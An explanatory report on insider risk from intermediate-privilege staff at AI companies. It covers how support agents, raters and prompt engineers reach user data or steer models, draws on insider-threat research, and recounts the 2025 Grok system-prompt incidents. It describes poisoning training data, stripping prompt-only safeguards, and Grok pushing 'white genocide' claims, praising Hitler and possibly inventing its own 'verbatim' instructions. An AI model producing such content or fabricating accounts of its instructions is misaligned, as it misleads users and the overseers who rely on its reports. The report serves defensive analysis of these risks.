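# Intermediate-privilege staff as a security and alignment risk in AI deployment

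## Who these staff are and what they can reach

Many people besides the engineers who build the models have some control over an AI company's products. A support agent can open a customer's account. A prompt engineer can rewrite the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. A freelance rater, paid hourly by an outside firm, has some influence over what the next version of the model learns. People in such jobs are intermediate-privilege staff, who can change a deployed model's behaviour or see sensitive data but cannot freely alter the model's code, training or weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Their access creates a risk that private information will leak and a separate risk that a model will start to behave in ways that nobody responsible for it approved.

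Many of these people do not work for the AI company. OpenAI lists the outsourcing firm TaskUs, in the Philippines, as a provider of customer support for its business products and of content moderation for some of them. Security specialists still count such workers as insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and its examples include vendors and repair staff. A narrower definition is enough for AI products: an insider is anyone whom an organisation has given access to its systems, data or premises, regardless of who employs them.

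The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privilege* as a right that permits access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. In a computer system, that means permission to read, change or run something. NIST defines *confidentiality* as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see or disclose information, and *integrity* as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies both terms to AI. Confidentiality protects the weights, the training data, what users type and what the model answers. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs the model. For example, a support agent who browses a celebrity's chats breaches confidentiality, and a prompt engineer who slips an unapproved sentence into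 a prompt breaches integrity.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Products differ, but her question usually takes roughly the following path.

A customer's message first reaches the account system, which checks who she is, what she pays for and whether the company has restricted her. Support agents working in this layer can typically see her email address and billing record, and they can often restore access for a locked-out customer, for instance by moving the account to a new email address. Trust-and-safety reviewers, who read flagged content and decide whether someone broke the rules, can suspend the account. None of this involves the model, but anyone who takes over the account can usually read her past conversations.

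The product's software then joins her question to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These instructions are text, often in plain English. One line might tell the model to refer questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist. Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change the answers every user gets within minutes, without retraining the model, as an unapproved edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025. Other businesses that build products on the model also write system prompts, so some of the people who steer it work for companies whose hiring the developer doesn't control.

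A safety classifier, a separate program that can block dangerous content, checks the user's question and later the model's answer. Engineers train it and set the threshold at which it blocks. Reviewers affect it more slowly, because their verdicts on flagged chats can be used as training examples for the next version. Some companies exempt particular customers from certain blocks, and an employee who grants exemptions can in effect turn those blocks off for one account.

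The model now computes an answer from its weights. Few people can copy or directly alter these, and intermediate-privilege staff by definition cannot. But the weights were trained partly on human feedback: people's ratings, comparisons and sample answers. Months earlier, a rater may have compared two answers about painkillers and marked the more cautious one as better. That judgement has since influenced the weights along with a great many others, and nobody can locate its effect within them.

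Finally, the company stores the exchange, and most of the human reading happens at this stage. OpenAI says its staff and outside service providers may open a consumer's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also sends selected portions to outside providers for data annotation and safety work. It says it logs all such access and requires staff to complete security and privacy training first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a stricter default. Its employees cannot read consumer conversations unless the user shares them as feedback or the company needs a review to enforce its usage policy. Only designated trust-and-safety staff may carry out those enforcement reviews.

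Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a further safeguard for users who let the company train on their chats. The company removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews the data. This helps, but a user who has typed her name, her doctor and her prescriptions into the chat can still be identified from the text. Anthropic says it will also filter or obscure sensitive details. Chats that its safety classifiers flag may be used to improve its trust-and-safety models whether or not the user allows training.

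For eligible business customers, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* feature adds an entry to the customer's activity feed every time an Anthropic employee views data the company has retained from that customer. The woman with the ibuprofen question is on a consumer plan, so she has to rely on the company's assurances. It is also unclear how many people could have read her message. OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of authorised personnel and Anthropic to "a small number" involved in model training, which could mean twenty people or several hundred.

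### What each role can reach

The table is a composite showing a typical division of access. Firms divide access differently, and one person may hold two of these roles.

| Role | Can usually read | Can usually change | Can usually switch off | Who employs and vets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Account and billing details; chats that a customer raises in a support request | Email address, login and subscription | An account; sometimes its extra login protection | Often an outside support firm, which hires and screens under contract |
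| Trust-and-safety reviewer | Flagged chats and the account history around them | Verdicts on cases; labels that may train classifiers | Accounts; a restriction, on appeal | The AI company for difficult cases, a moderation firm for volume |
| Prompt engineer | The system prompt, test results, sometimes samples of live chats | The system prompt and the descriptions of the model's tools | Any safeguard that exists only as a written instruction | The AI company, or a business that builds on its model; ordinary staff checks |
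| Data rater | The prompts and answers in an assigned batch, some of them from real users | Ratings and sample answers that go into training | Nothing directly | A data-labelling vendor, often on a freelance basis; identity and skills checks |
| Vendor's contractor (tester or project lead) | Whatever the client's platform exposes, sometimes unreleased models | Test findings, task instructions, other raters' work | Usually nothing, though the client may supply a model with safeguards already off | The vendor; the AI company may never meet them |
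| Full developer | Code, training data, logs, in some cases weights | Code, training runs and, with approval, weights | Classifiers and logging, subject to review | The AI company, with closer checks for the most sensitive posts |

The column on switching off needs the most careful reading. A prompt engineer has no authority over the safety classifiers but can, by deleting a sentence, remove a safeguard that exists only in the system prompt. A tester might never switch anything off yet still work every day with a model that lacks its usual protections, as some contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms have done.

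Nobody outside a company can fill in this table with its real numbers. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and how many can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters. They want this information in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would also help a malicious insider. They acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

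### When a staff member's change is an alignment failure

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls a model misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. Research on misalignment mostly looks for the cause in a training process that produced something other than what the developer wanted. Intermediate-privilege staff can cause it in a well-trained model, because part of training a model well is teaching it to follow the system prompt. If someone adds a line that favours one brand of painkiller, the model follows it, and a woman who takes blood-pressure tablets gets advice that the company never approved. Good training may lead the model to refuse a flagrantly harmful instruction, but it would probably accept a brand preference. Approved and unapproved lines reach the model as the same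 kind of text, with nothing to show who signed off on them.

Changes to training data take effect more slowly than changes to a prompt, which can be undone by restoring the old text, but they last longer. What the model learns from altered data stays in its weights until the developer trains it out. Such changes are also harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag altered code, while a poisoned training example is absorbed into the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. Crude tampering with the weights themselves is easier to catch, because developers save snapshots throughout training and record the model's error at each one, so sudden damage stands out. The weights are the most closely guarded layer, but in this respect they are easier to inspect than the training data that hourly-paid raters work on.

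Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies check post-training data (the smaller, mostly private sets of examples that shape a model's behaviour after the bulk of its training) less rigorously than text from the public internet. Companies expect strangers to plant bad text on the web but may underestimate the risk from insiders. This is a judgement rather than a measured result. A single rater also supplies only a small fraction of the data, so access to the training set gives them far less than control over the model.

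Editing a system prompt is arguably only a security failure, because it leaves the weights unchanged and, on a strict reading of the definition, changes the model's instructions but not its goals. Tampering with training examples is harder to describe as only a security failure, because it changes the model's own dispositions. In practice, the distinction matters little to users, who get the same bad answer either way, and tests before release cannot catch a prompt that someone edits afterwards.

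Deciding what counts as "intended" is harder. A business that builds on someone else's model may want a brand preference that the model's developer would dislike. A company with no procedure for approving prompt edits can hardly tell which edits were unauthorised.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In a guide written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under three conditions: means, motive and opportunity. They take the scheme from forthcoming work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and apply it to misbehaving AI systems as well as to people. Means is the technical ability to cause harm, including covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to act undetected, given the access controls, permissions and monitoring in place. Harm requires all three, so a developer can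 argue that a deployment is safe by showing that one is missing, though the guide advises providing evidence on each in case one argument fails.

The guide deals with catastrophes in which an employee uses an unreleased model to develop a bioweapon, sabotages AI research or steals the weights. Getting the means to do such harm is a real obstacle, and the guide measures an insider's means by their skills plus any extra help from the internal model. Means are barely an obstacle at a support desk, where staff can read a stranger's chats with a search box and skew a chatbot with one sentence of English.

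A company cannot rely much on staff lacking a motive, either. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and an AI company knows less about a vendor's freelancers than about staff it has interviewed. Opportunity is therefore the condition a company can do most about. Delaney and colleagues think arguments that staff lack opportunity are strongest when the company regularly has people try to defeat its controls.

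The guide classes an updated system prompt as a minor change, which does not by itself bring a system into the scope of a new report. That makes sense in a document about dangerous capabilities, but it is a poor fit for the risk from intermediate-privilege staff, because the change a prompt engineer is best placed to make counts as minor.

### Malicious, careless and deceived insiders

The three conditions describe someone who intends harm, but much insider harm is unintentional. Pistillo and colleagues stress that the usual definitions of insider risk do not require malicious intent.

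Malicious insiders exist at every rank. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden tampering with AI models, cites press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. An intern who can alter training code has more than intermediate privilege, despite the junior title. CISA also counts insiders who collude with an outsider as malicious; the outsider is often a criminal who has recruited them.

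A careless insider harms the organisation without wanting to. CISA gives the example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive business document to a competitor. It distinguishes such accidents from negligence, in which people know the rule and ignore it. A prompt engineer who knowingly breaks company policy by pushing an untested edit to every user would be negligent.

A deceived insider acts on someone else's plan. For example, a thief calls a helpful support agent, poses as a customer who has lost her phone, and gets into her account when the agent resets the login. This is social engineering, which means obtaining access by deceiving a person instead of breaking a technical barrier. The caller has the motive, while the agent supplies the means and the opportunity. CISA classifies an employee's click on a link in a fraudulent email as an accident, which somewhat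 obscures the sender's role. The agency does seem to take deception more seriously now. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the September 2026 revision of CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* added material on AI that people use to manipulate or deceive.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of insider incidents by cause. Across 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, negligence accounted for 53 per cent, malicious insiders for 27 per cent and stolen credentials for 20 per cent. Credential theft is only a proxy for deception, since thieves can get a password without fooling anyone. The study covers companies of all kinds, each of which had suffered at least one serious incident, and its sponsor, DTEX, sells security products. Despite these limits, the split matters for choosing defences, because background checks are meant to detect motive, and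 in nearly three-quarters of these incidents (negligence and stolen credentials together) the insider had no malicious motive.

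## What research on insiders has found

Most research on insiders concerns the minority who meant harm, and it starts from offenders who were caught. The largest collection of cases belongs to the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It began with 150 cases that occurred in critical US industries between 1996 and 2002, which CERT studied with the US Secret Service. It has since grown to more than 3,000 cases (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, 2021). The collection includes only publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Researchers record details such as the method, the industry and what was happening in the insider's life beforehand.

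In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, Shaw and Sellers combined earlier studies with case histories, mainly of American spies and saboteurs, to learn how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. Bunn and Sagan wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) for managers of nuclear sites but took many of their examples from banks, armies, spy agencies and bodyguards. They chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, so their ten lessons show how safeguards fail but not how often.

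### How an employee turns

Shaw and Sellers describe four things that build up, roughly in this order. A person arrives with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a record of breaking rules or friends in a hostile group. The person then comes under stress, perhaps from a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review. Next, the person starts behaving in ways that colleagues notice, such as missing work, picking fights or ignoring security rules. Finally, the employer mishandles the behavior by doing nothing or by acting so harshly that the risk goes up. Very few employees show all four, and a competent intervention can stop the progression.

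In two studies, most insider offences followed trouble at work. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78 per cent of insiders had suffered at least one bad event at work before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent before they handed over secrets. Bunn and Sagan cite a Carnegie Mellon study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, in which 92 per cent of the attacks followed an event such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. In CERT's collection of 3,000 cases, the most common stressor by far is the end of a job. Researchers recorded a termination in 375 cases and a resignation in 245, compared with 33 cases of emerging money trouble. These numbers are small relative to the total, perhaps because public records often leave out what was happening in an offender's life.

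*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that most known insiders turn after they join, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for years. One of the two guards who killed Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her longtime favourite. A background check at hiring is done before most of the relevant events have happened.

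Coercion can make well-adjusted employees help with a crime, so Shaw and Sellers go too far when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". In 2004 thieves robbed the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers working together. The thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them carry out £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Even if a coerced act doesn't count as hostile, the bank still lost the money.

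Grievance seems to matter most in sabotage. Colleagues already saw well over half of the computer saboteurs as disgruntled. Grievance seems to matter less in leaks and data theft. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), only 4 per cent of breaches by staff who abused their access involved a grudge. A third involved money and 60 per cent involved convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account in order to work from home. The two findings are compatible because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data demonstrably reached an unauthorised party, which excludes sabotage such as wiping a server. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, a resentful worker is more likely to be behind a vandalised system prompt, and a careless or bribed one behind leaked chats.

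An insider can also have several motives at once. Robert Hanssen, the FBI analyst who spied for Russia, wanted money, but investigators also listed low self-esteem, a wish to show off his intellect and a belief that he could get away with it.

In CERT's data, the method of sabotage that researchers recorded most often was modifying critical data (135 cases), compared with 91 cases of deleting it and 42 of inserting malicious code. This is directly relevant to AI products because prompt engineers and raters change text and data as part of their job.

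### Warning signs and how employers handled them

Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97 per cent of the computer saboteurs before the attack, and the organisations ignored it. Signs of a plan are rarer. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on financial firms' systems in which the planning was noticeable in 37 per cent of cases. In 31 per cent of cases, someone else knew details of the plan, most often a coworker.

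Bunn and Sagan's account of the Fort Hood shooting shows how an employer can miss something obvious. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people in 2009, had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years. Removing him would have required a slow, tedious procedure, and the army needed his specialty. His superiors also knew that he would soon transfer and no longer be their responsibility, and they gave him good reviews. The army kept detailed files only at the local base and destroyed them when an officer moved on. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching his emails to a known extremist. Apart from the emails, the same failures could occur in a large company with a troublesome employee.

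Acting on the signs can also backfire. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and began hacking the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. They also cite a finding that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. Dismissal is often right, but the employer has to cut off access at the same time. The US Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon after a violent episode and a demotion but left her access to classified systems, which proved more dangerous.

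Insiders also learn where the gaps in security are and can time a theft to exploit them. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the next building set it off.

### What caught offenders cannot show

These percentages are a poor guide to who will offend next. A manager who knows that 92 per cent of saboteurs had a bad event at work first still knows almost nothing about what share of people with a bad event become saboteurs. That share must be tiny, since most workers sooner or later quarrel with a boss or get a poor review. To estimate it, researchers would need to follow colleagues who had similar experiences and did not offend, and none of these three bodies of work includes such a group. A manager who treats the signs as a forecast will mostly get false alarms. Shaw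 and Sellers concede that the ability to predict harmful insiders is "not well established".

Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they were. An investigator who knows how a case ended searches the person's past for warnings, and almost anyone's past contains a few.

A case enters CERT's collection only if somebody notices the harm, the matter becomes public, and a court finds against the insider. If a firm quietly lets an offender go, the case is left out. Careful offenders may also be missing. Hanssen searched the FBI's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided posts that would have required a lie-detector test. The FBI eventually caught him, but others who took similar precautions may have escaped.

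This selection probably matters more for AI products than for banks, which supply much of the data. Finance and insurance account for 28 per cent of the victims whose industry CERT recorded, and information technology for 6.5 per cent. Someone eventually notices the missing money when a bank clerk steals, but nothing goes missing when a reviewer reads a stranger's chats out of curiosity, and a rater's dishonest score looks like an honest opinion. A collection of court cases is therefore least likely to include the abuses that intermediate-privilege staff can most easily commit.

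Gardner and colleagues defend their method by arguing that surveys and synthetic data also have problems, and that documented incidents are among the most dependable data available. The argument is fair for studying how insiders operate, but court cases can't show how common they are.

### How often it happens and what it costs

Most people get their figures on the frequency and cost of insider incidents from two annual reports. The Ponemon Institute produces one, with sponsorship from DTEX. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, produces the other from data that nearly a hundred organisations contribute. Verizon thanks DTEX staff among its research partners, so the two reports aren't wholly independent.

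Ponemon Institute defines an insider incident as one that diminishes a company's core data, networks or systems. The definition includes attacks by outsiders who log in with stolen credentials. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) uses this definition and puts the average annual cost at $19.5 million per organisation, from about 25 incidents. Negligence accounts for $10.3 million of this, malicious insiders for $4.7 million and stolen credentials for $4.5 million. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident.

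These numbers are somewhat doubtful. Dividing the study's 7,490 incidents by its 354 organisations gives 21 each, not 25. Organisations with fewer than 500 staff reported average costs of $8.9 million, or at least $17,800 per employee, compared with under $400 per employee at those with more than 75,000 staff. The small firms in the sample may have had an unusually bad year. Malicious incidents also cost slightly less on average ($742,125) than negligent ones ($747,107), which is unexpected if malice is the graver danger. This evidence is too weak to justify an AI company budgeting $19.5 million.

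Verizon defines an incident more broadly, as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, whoever caused it. In the year to October 2025 it examined more than 22,000 incidents that met its stricter definition of a breach. People inside the organisation were involved in 12 per cent of these breaches, down from 18 per cent the year before, and most of those cases were mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, a little over 3 per cent of the total, compared with 7 per cent in the previous report and 8 per cent in the one before that. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in who contributes data.

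The two reports' findings are closer than they appear from their headline figures. Excluding stolen credentials, about a third of the incidents in Ponemon Institute's report were malicious. In Verizon's data, misuse makes up about 30 per cent of misuse and error combined. But Verizon counts the many employees who emailed files home as misuse, so the malicious share is much smaller than 30 per cent.

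Neither report has much evidence about vendors' staff. Verizon counts independent contractors as internal but puts suppliers and outsourced IT support in a separate category of "partners", which would probably include a support agent employed by an outside firm. It found few breaches that partners themselves had caused. Vendors may rarely cause breaches, or their clients may seldom find out when they do.

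### Two hundred people or fifty thousand

Nobody has measured the chance that any one person with access will abuse it, which is what an AI company would most like to know. If each person's yearly chance of serious abuse is *p*, and people act independently, the chance of at least one case in a year among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 2 per cent for a group of 200, perhaps the developers with the deepest access. For 50,000 people, a plausible size for a large pool of raters and support agents, it would be about 99 per cent, with five cases expected in an average year.

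The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly chance per person | 200 people | 5,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 99% | almost 100% |

Ponemon Institute's average of 6.3 malicious incidents a year would match the middle row in a workforce of 63,000. Some organisations in its sample are far smaller, which points to a higher rate. However, the sample includes only organisations that had insider incidents, and many of the malicious incidents would not count as serious abuse.

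The weakest assumption is that insiders act independently. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 per cent of insider crimes were conspiracies, yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Workers at one site can share a manager, a pay dispute and a group chat. An outsider with money can also approach many of them at once, as criminals did with support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. If the expected number of offenders stays the same, clustering makes a year with any cases less likely but raises the number of cases in such a year. For example, if the same five expected offenders in a pool of 50,000 came in groups of ten, the chance of any case in a given year would be about 39 per cent, but each incident would involve ten offenders.

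Whether everyone has the same chance matters much less. In a large group, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual chances, so a few risky people among many safe ones produce nearly the same risk as the same total spread evenly. But the distribution does affect the remedy. Verizon's contributors report that a small group of employees commits a disproportionate share of policy violations, and if serious abuse follows the same pattern, finding those few would help a great deal.

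Turnover increases the expected number of people who sign up already intending harm. If a vendor fills 50,000 places four times a year, 200,000 people pass through, and the expected number of such cases is four times what it would be if each place were filled once. The number of places is still the right figure for estimating cases that arise from grievances built up on the job.

Access and potential harm also differ between the groups, which can reverse the comparison. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 200 developers produce 0.02 expected cases a year and the 50,000 others produce five, a ratio of 1 to 250. If one developer's abuse does more than 250 times the damage of one rater's, the developers are the greater risk. That seems easily possible if the developer steals model weights and the rater leaks a single conversation. A support agent who can open any account could do damage somewhere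 between the two. People whose job is to watch others also need attention. In another set of figures that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

### What carries over to outsourced AI work

None of these studies looked at data raters or chatbot support agents, so applying the findings to them takes some guesswork. Martin and Mercer note that people who fine-tune AI systems tend to be poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown", but neither low pay nor unknown values make someone dishonest.

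The findings about grievance probably apply to freelancers too. A freelancer can feel cheated over pay or humiliated by an abrupt suspension, just as an employee can, and may have less loyalty to hold them back. The findings about money should also apply, since the same bribe is worth more to someone on low wages. The point about leaving should apply as well. However, while a manager in an ordinary office can watch for departures, people in work that runs by the batch or the month leave so often that a departure loses most of its value as a warning sign.

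The findings on warning signs are the least likely to apply to AI raters. Shaw and Sellers rely on signs that colleagues can see, such as lateness, arguments or drinking. A rater who works alone at home for a client she has never met can be in serious distress without anyone noticing. Some evidence would remain, because in the study of financial firms roughly nine-tenths of the noticeable planning left traces online. But someone has to look for those traces, and the vendor and its client may each assume the other is doing so, as the two offices did in the Fort Hood case.

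Short contracts also break up a person's record. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, doing maintenance and carrying supplies. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and talked of holy war, and none of his fellow union members seems to have reported it. There is no sign that he harmed the plants, though Yemen later arrested him over alleged al-Qaeda involvement. A freelancer who moves between data-labelling vendors has an even less complete record, and a vendor that reports its own worker risks annoying the client.

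The critical path relies on an employer who knows its staff and steps in early, and that idea therefore transfers badly. Casinos and diamond mines may be a better model for this kind of work than intelligence agencies. According to Bunn and Sagan, these businesses assume that some employees will steal, search employees, and accept that small thefts will still happen. Some useful measures don't require knowing the worker. Verizon suggests reviewing the recent activity of anyone with highly sensitive access who resigns or loses their job, and says this has caught numerous breaches. A client could do the same for a contractor whose project is ending, if the vendor tells it who is leaving.

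## Changing a model's behaviour through its system prompt

The system prompt is probably the easiest piece of data for a saboteur at an AI company to change with a large effect. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### From one edit to every conversation

Companies differ in the details, but an employee usually changes a system prompt by editing a text file. xAI keeps Grok's prompts as templates, which, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, contain the instructions and context that the model receives. The employee adds or deletes a sentence and submits the new version. Version-control software typically records the old and new wording, the author and the time. If the company requires a review, a colleague reads the changes and approves them, perhaps after trying the new prompt on some test questions. The company's servers then load the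 new text, and the product inserts it before users' messages from then on.

Changing a model's behaviour through its system prompt is much easier than changing the model itself. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is not easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that a company could try to brute-force it through the system prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Anthropic first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Anyone able to edit the system prompt could get a cruder version of the same effect by typing "mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer".

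Someone editing a system prompt needs permission to change one file and deploy it, but doesn't need a computing budget or programming skills. Because every conversation starts from the same file, changing the model's behaviour for ten million users takes no more work than changing it for one.

Companies have good reasons to change system prompts quickly. When the writer Drew Breunig went through Claude's 17,000-word system prompt in 2025, he found many patches for problems that had turned up after release. One was an instruction to recognise Donald Trump as president, because the model's training data ended before the election. A week-long review would leave such a fault in place for a week, so companies are under steady pressure to keep reviews light. Reviews are also hard to do well, because a reviewer has to guess how the model will apply a new sentence to questions nobody has asked yet.

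### Two unapproved edits to Grok

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found it because Grok showed its prompt to people who asked. VentureBeat reported that one of them, who posts on X as Wyatt Walls, shared screenshots.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said the employee thought the change would help and had pushed it through "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. Press reports called the block brief but gave no start time.

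If Babuschkin's account is right, the insider was careless rather than malicious. He also said that the system was "working as it should", which is partly true. Openness let outsiders catch the edit, but only after it had gone live, and only because a stranger was curious. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

The second edit, which was much more obvious, came at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Users who asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player had earned, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the broadcaster CNBC had reproduced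 the behaviour. The off-topic replies went on for several hours, according to Platformer, and someone then deleted many of them.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values, and that whoever made it had got around the existing review of prompt changes. This doesn't sit easily with February, when an employee had apparently needed nobody's approval. Perhaps xAI introduced a review in the three months between, or perhaps it had a review that people could skip.

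VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not name anyone, publish the text of the edit or explain how it got past the company's checks. The company also did not say whether anyone lost their job. Yet it gave the time of the edit to within minutes, which suggests that it had a log, and such a log normally records whose account made the change.

One version of the missing text came from Grok itself, which gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it called the verbatim wording of an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'" as real. Such an instruction would fit Grok's behaviour. But Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warned that Grok might have invented the text, since chatbots often produce convincing fabrications and Grok was also citing users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it.

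Some people doubted that a rogue employee was responsible. Gizmodo noted that xAI never said in its statement that an employee had made the change, and suspected Musk, the company's owner. Musk was born in South Africa and had often made similar claims, including on the day after the incident. But an owner who wants a different prompt can order one and has no need to evade his own company's review. No public evidence establishes who made the edit, and xAI, which could settle the question, has given outsiders nothing they could check.

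### July 2025: the company's own instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. This time xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot rather than an unauthorised edit. It said the update, made at about 11 PM Pacific time the night before, had brought deprecated instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one of the instructions, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to xAI, the update made the bot draw on users' existing posts even when those contained extremist views.

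Another possible cause was an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which xAI had openly added over the preceding holiday weekend (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On the morning of 8 July, before most of the uproar, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described users' complaints about the result.

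xAI blamed the old instructions that had come back and not the new ones it had just approved. Outsiders can't separate the two effects, because both sets of instructions pushed Grok in the same direction at the same time. Either way, the words were xAI's own.

### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

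Outsiders can't see whether a second person now approves every edit. A rule about editing prompts might not prevent another incident like the one in July, when a change to other code brought back the harmful instructions. A review has to cover everything that can alter the text the model receives, including old instructions that nobody has deleted.

The evidence on the response team is discouraging. Less than two months after the team was promised, an update that led to praise of Hitler stayed live for 16 hours, longer than the May replies seem to have lasted. The worst posts may have started well into those 16 hours, but a team watching a bot that posts in public should still have been able to switch it off sooner. If the team lacked the authority to do that, the hours it worked made little difference.

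xAI did publish its prompts, and this put it ahead of most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic has done so since August 2024 and logs its changes, but only for its own website and apps. Businesses that reach the model directly through its programming interface, or API, are not covered. The published text also leaves out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use.

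Publishing the system prompt soon helped outsiders assess xAI's explanations. Days after the May edit, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI attributed this to a "programming error", and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company blamed the earlier unauthorised change. But Dave Lee, in a Bloomberg column republished by TechCentral, pointed out that the approved prompt, by then public, told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". He argued that the bot had done what xAI asked of it.

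xAI's published record of Grok's prompts was incomplete, however. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the sentence xAI blamed in July 2025, about not being afraid to offend, appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new version automatically. According to SourcePulse, by the end of May 2026 the collection had not changed for six months. xAI had revised Grok's prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so it seems more likely that the company had stopped publishing changes than that it had stopped making them. Later in 2026, xAI released the code of a separate coding product, Grok Build, including its system prompts, but Willison found that the release contained no history of earlier versions.

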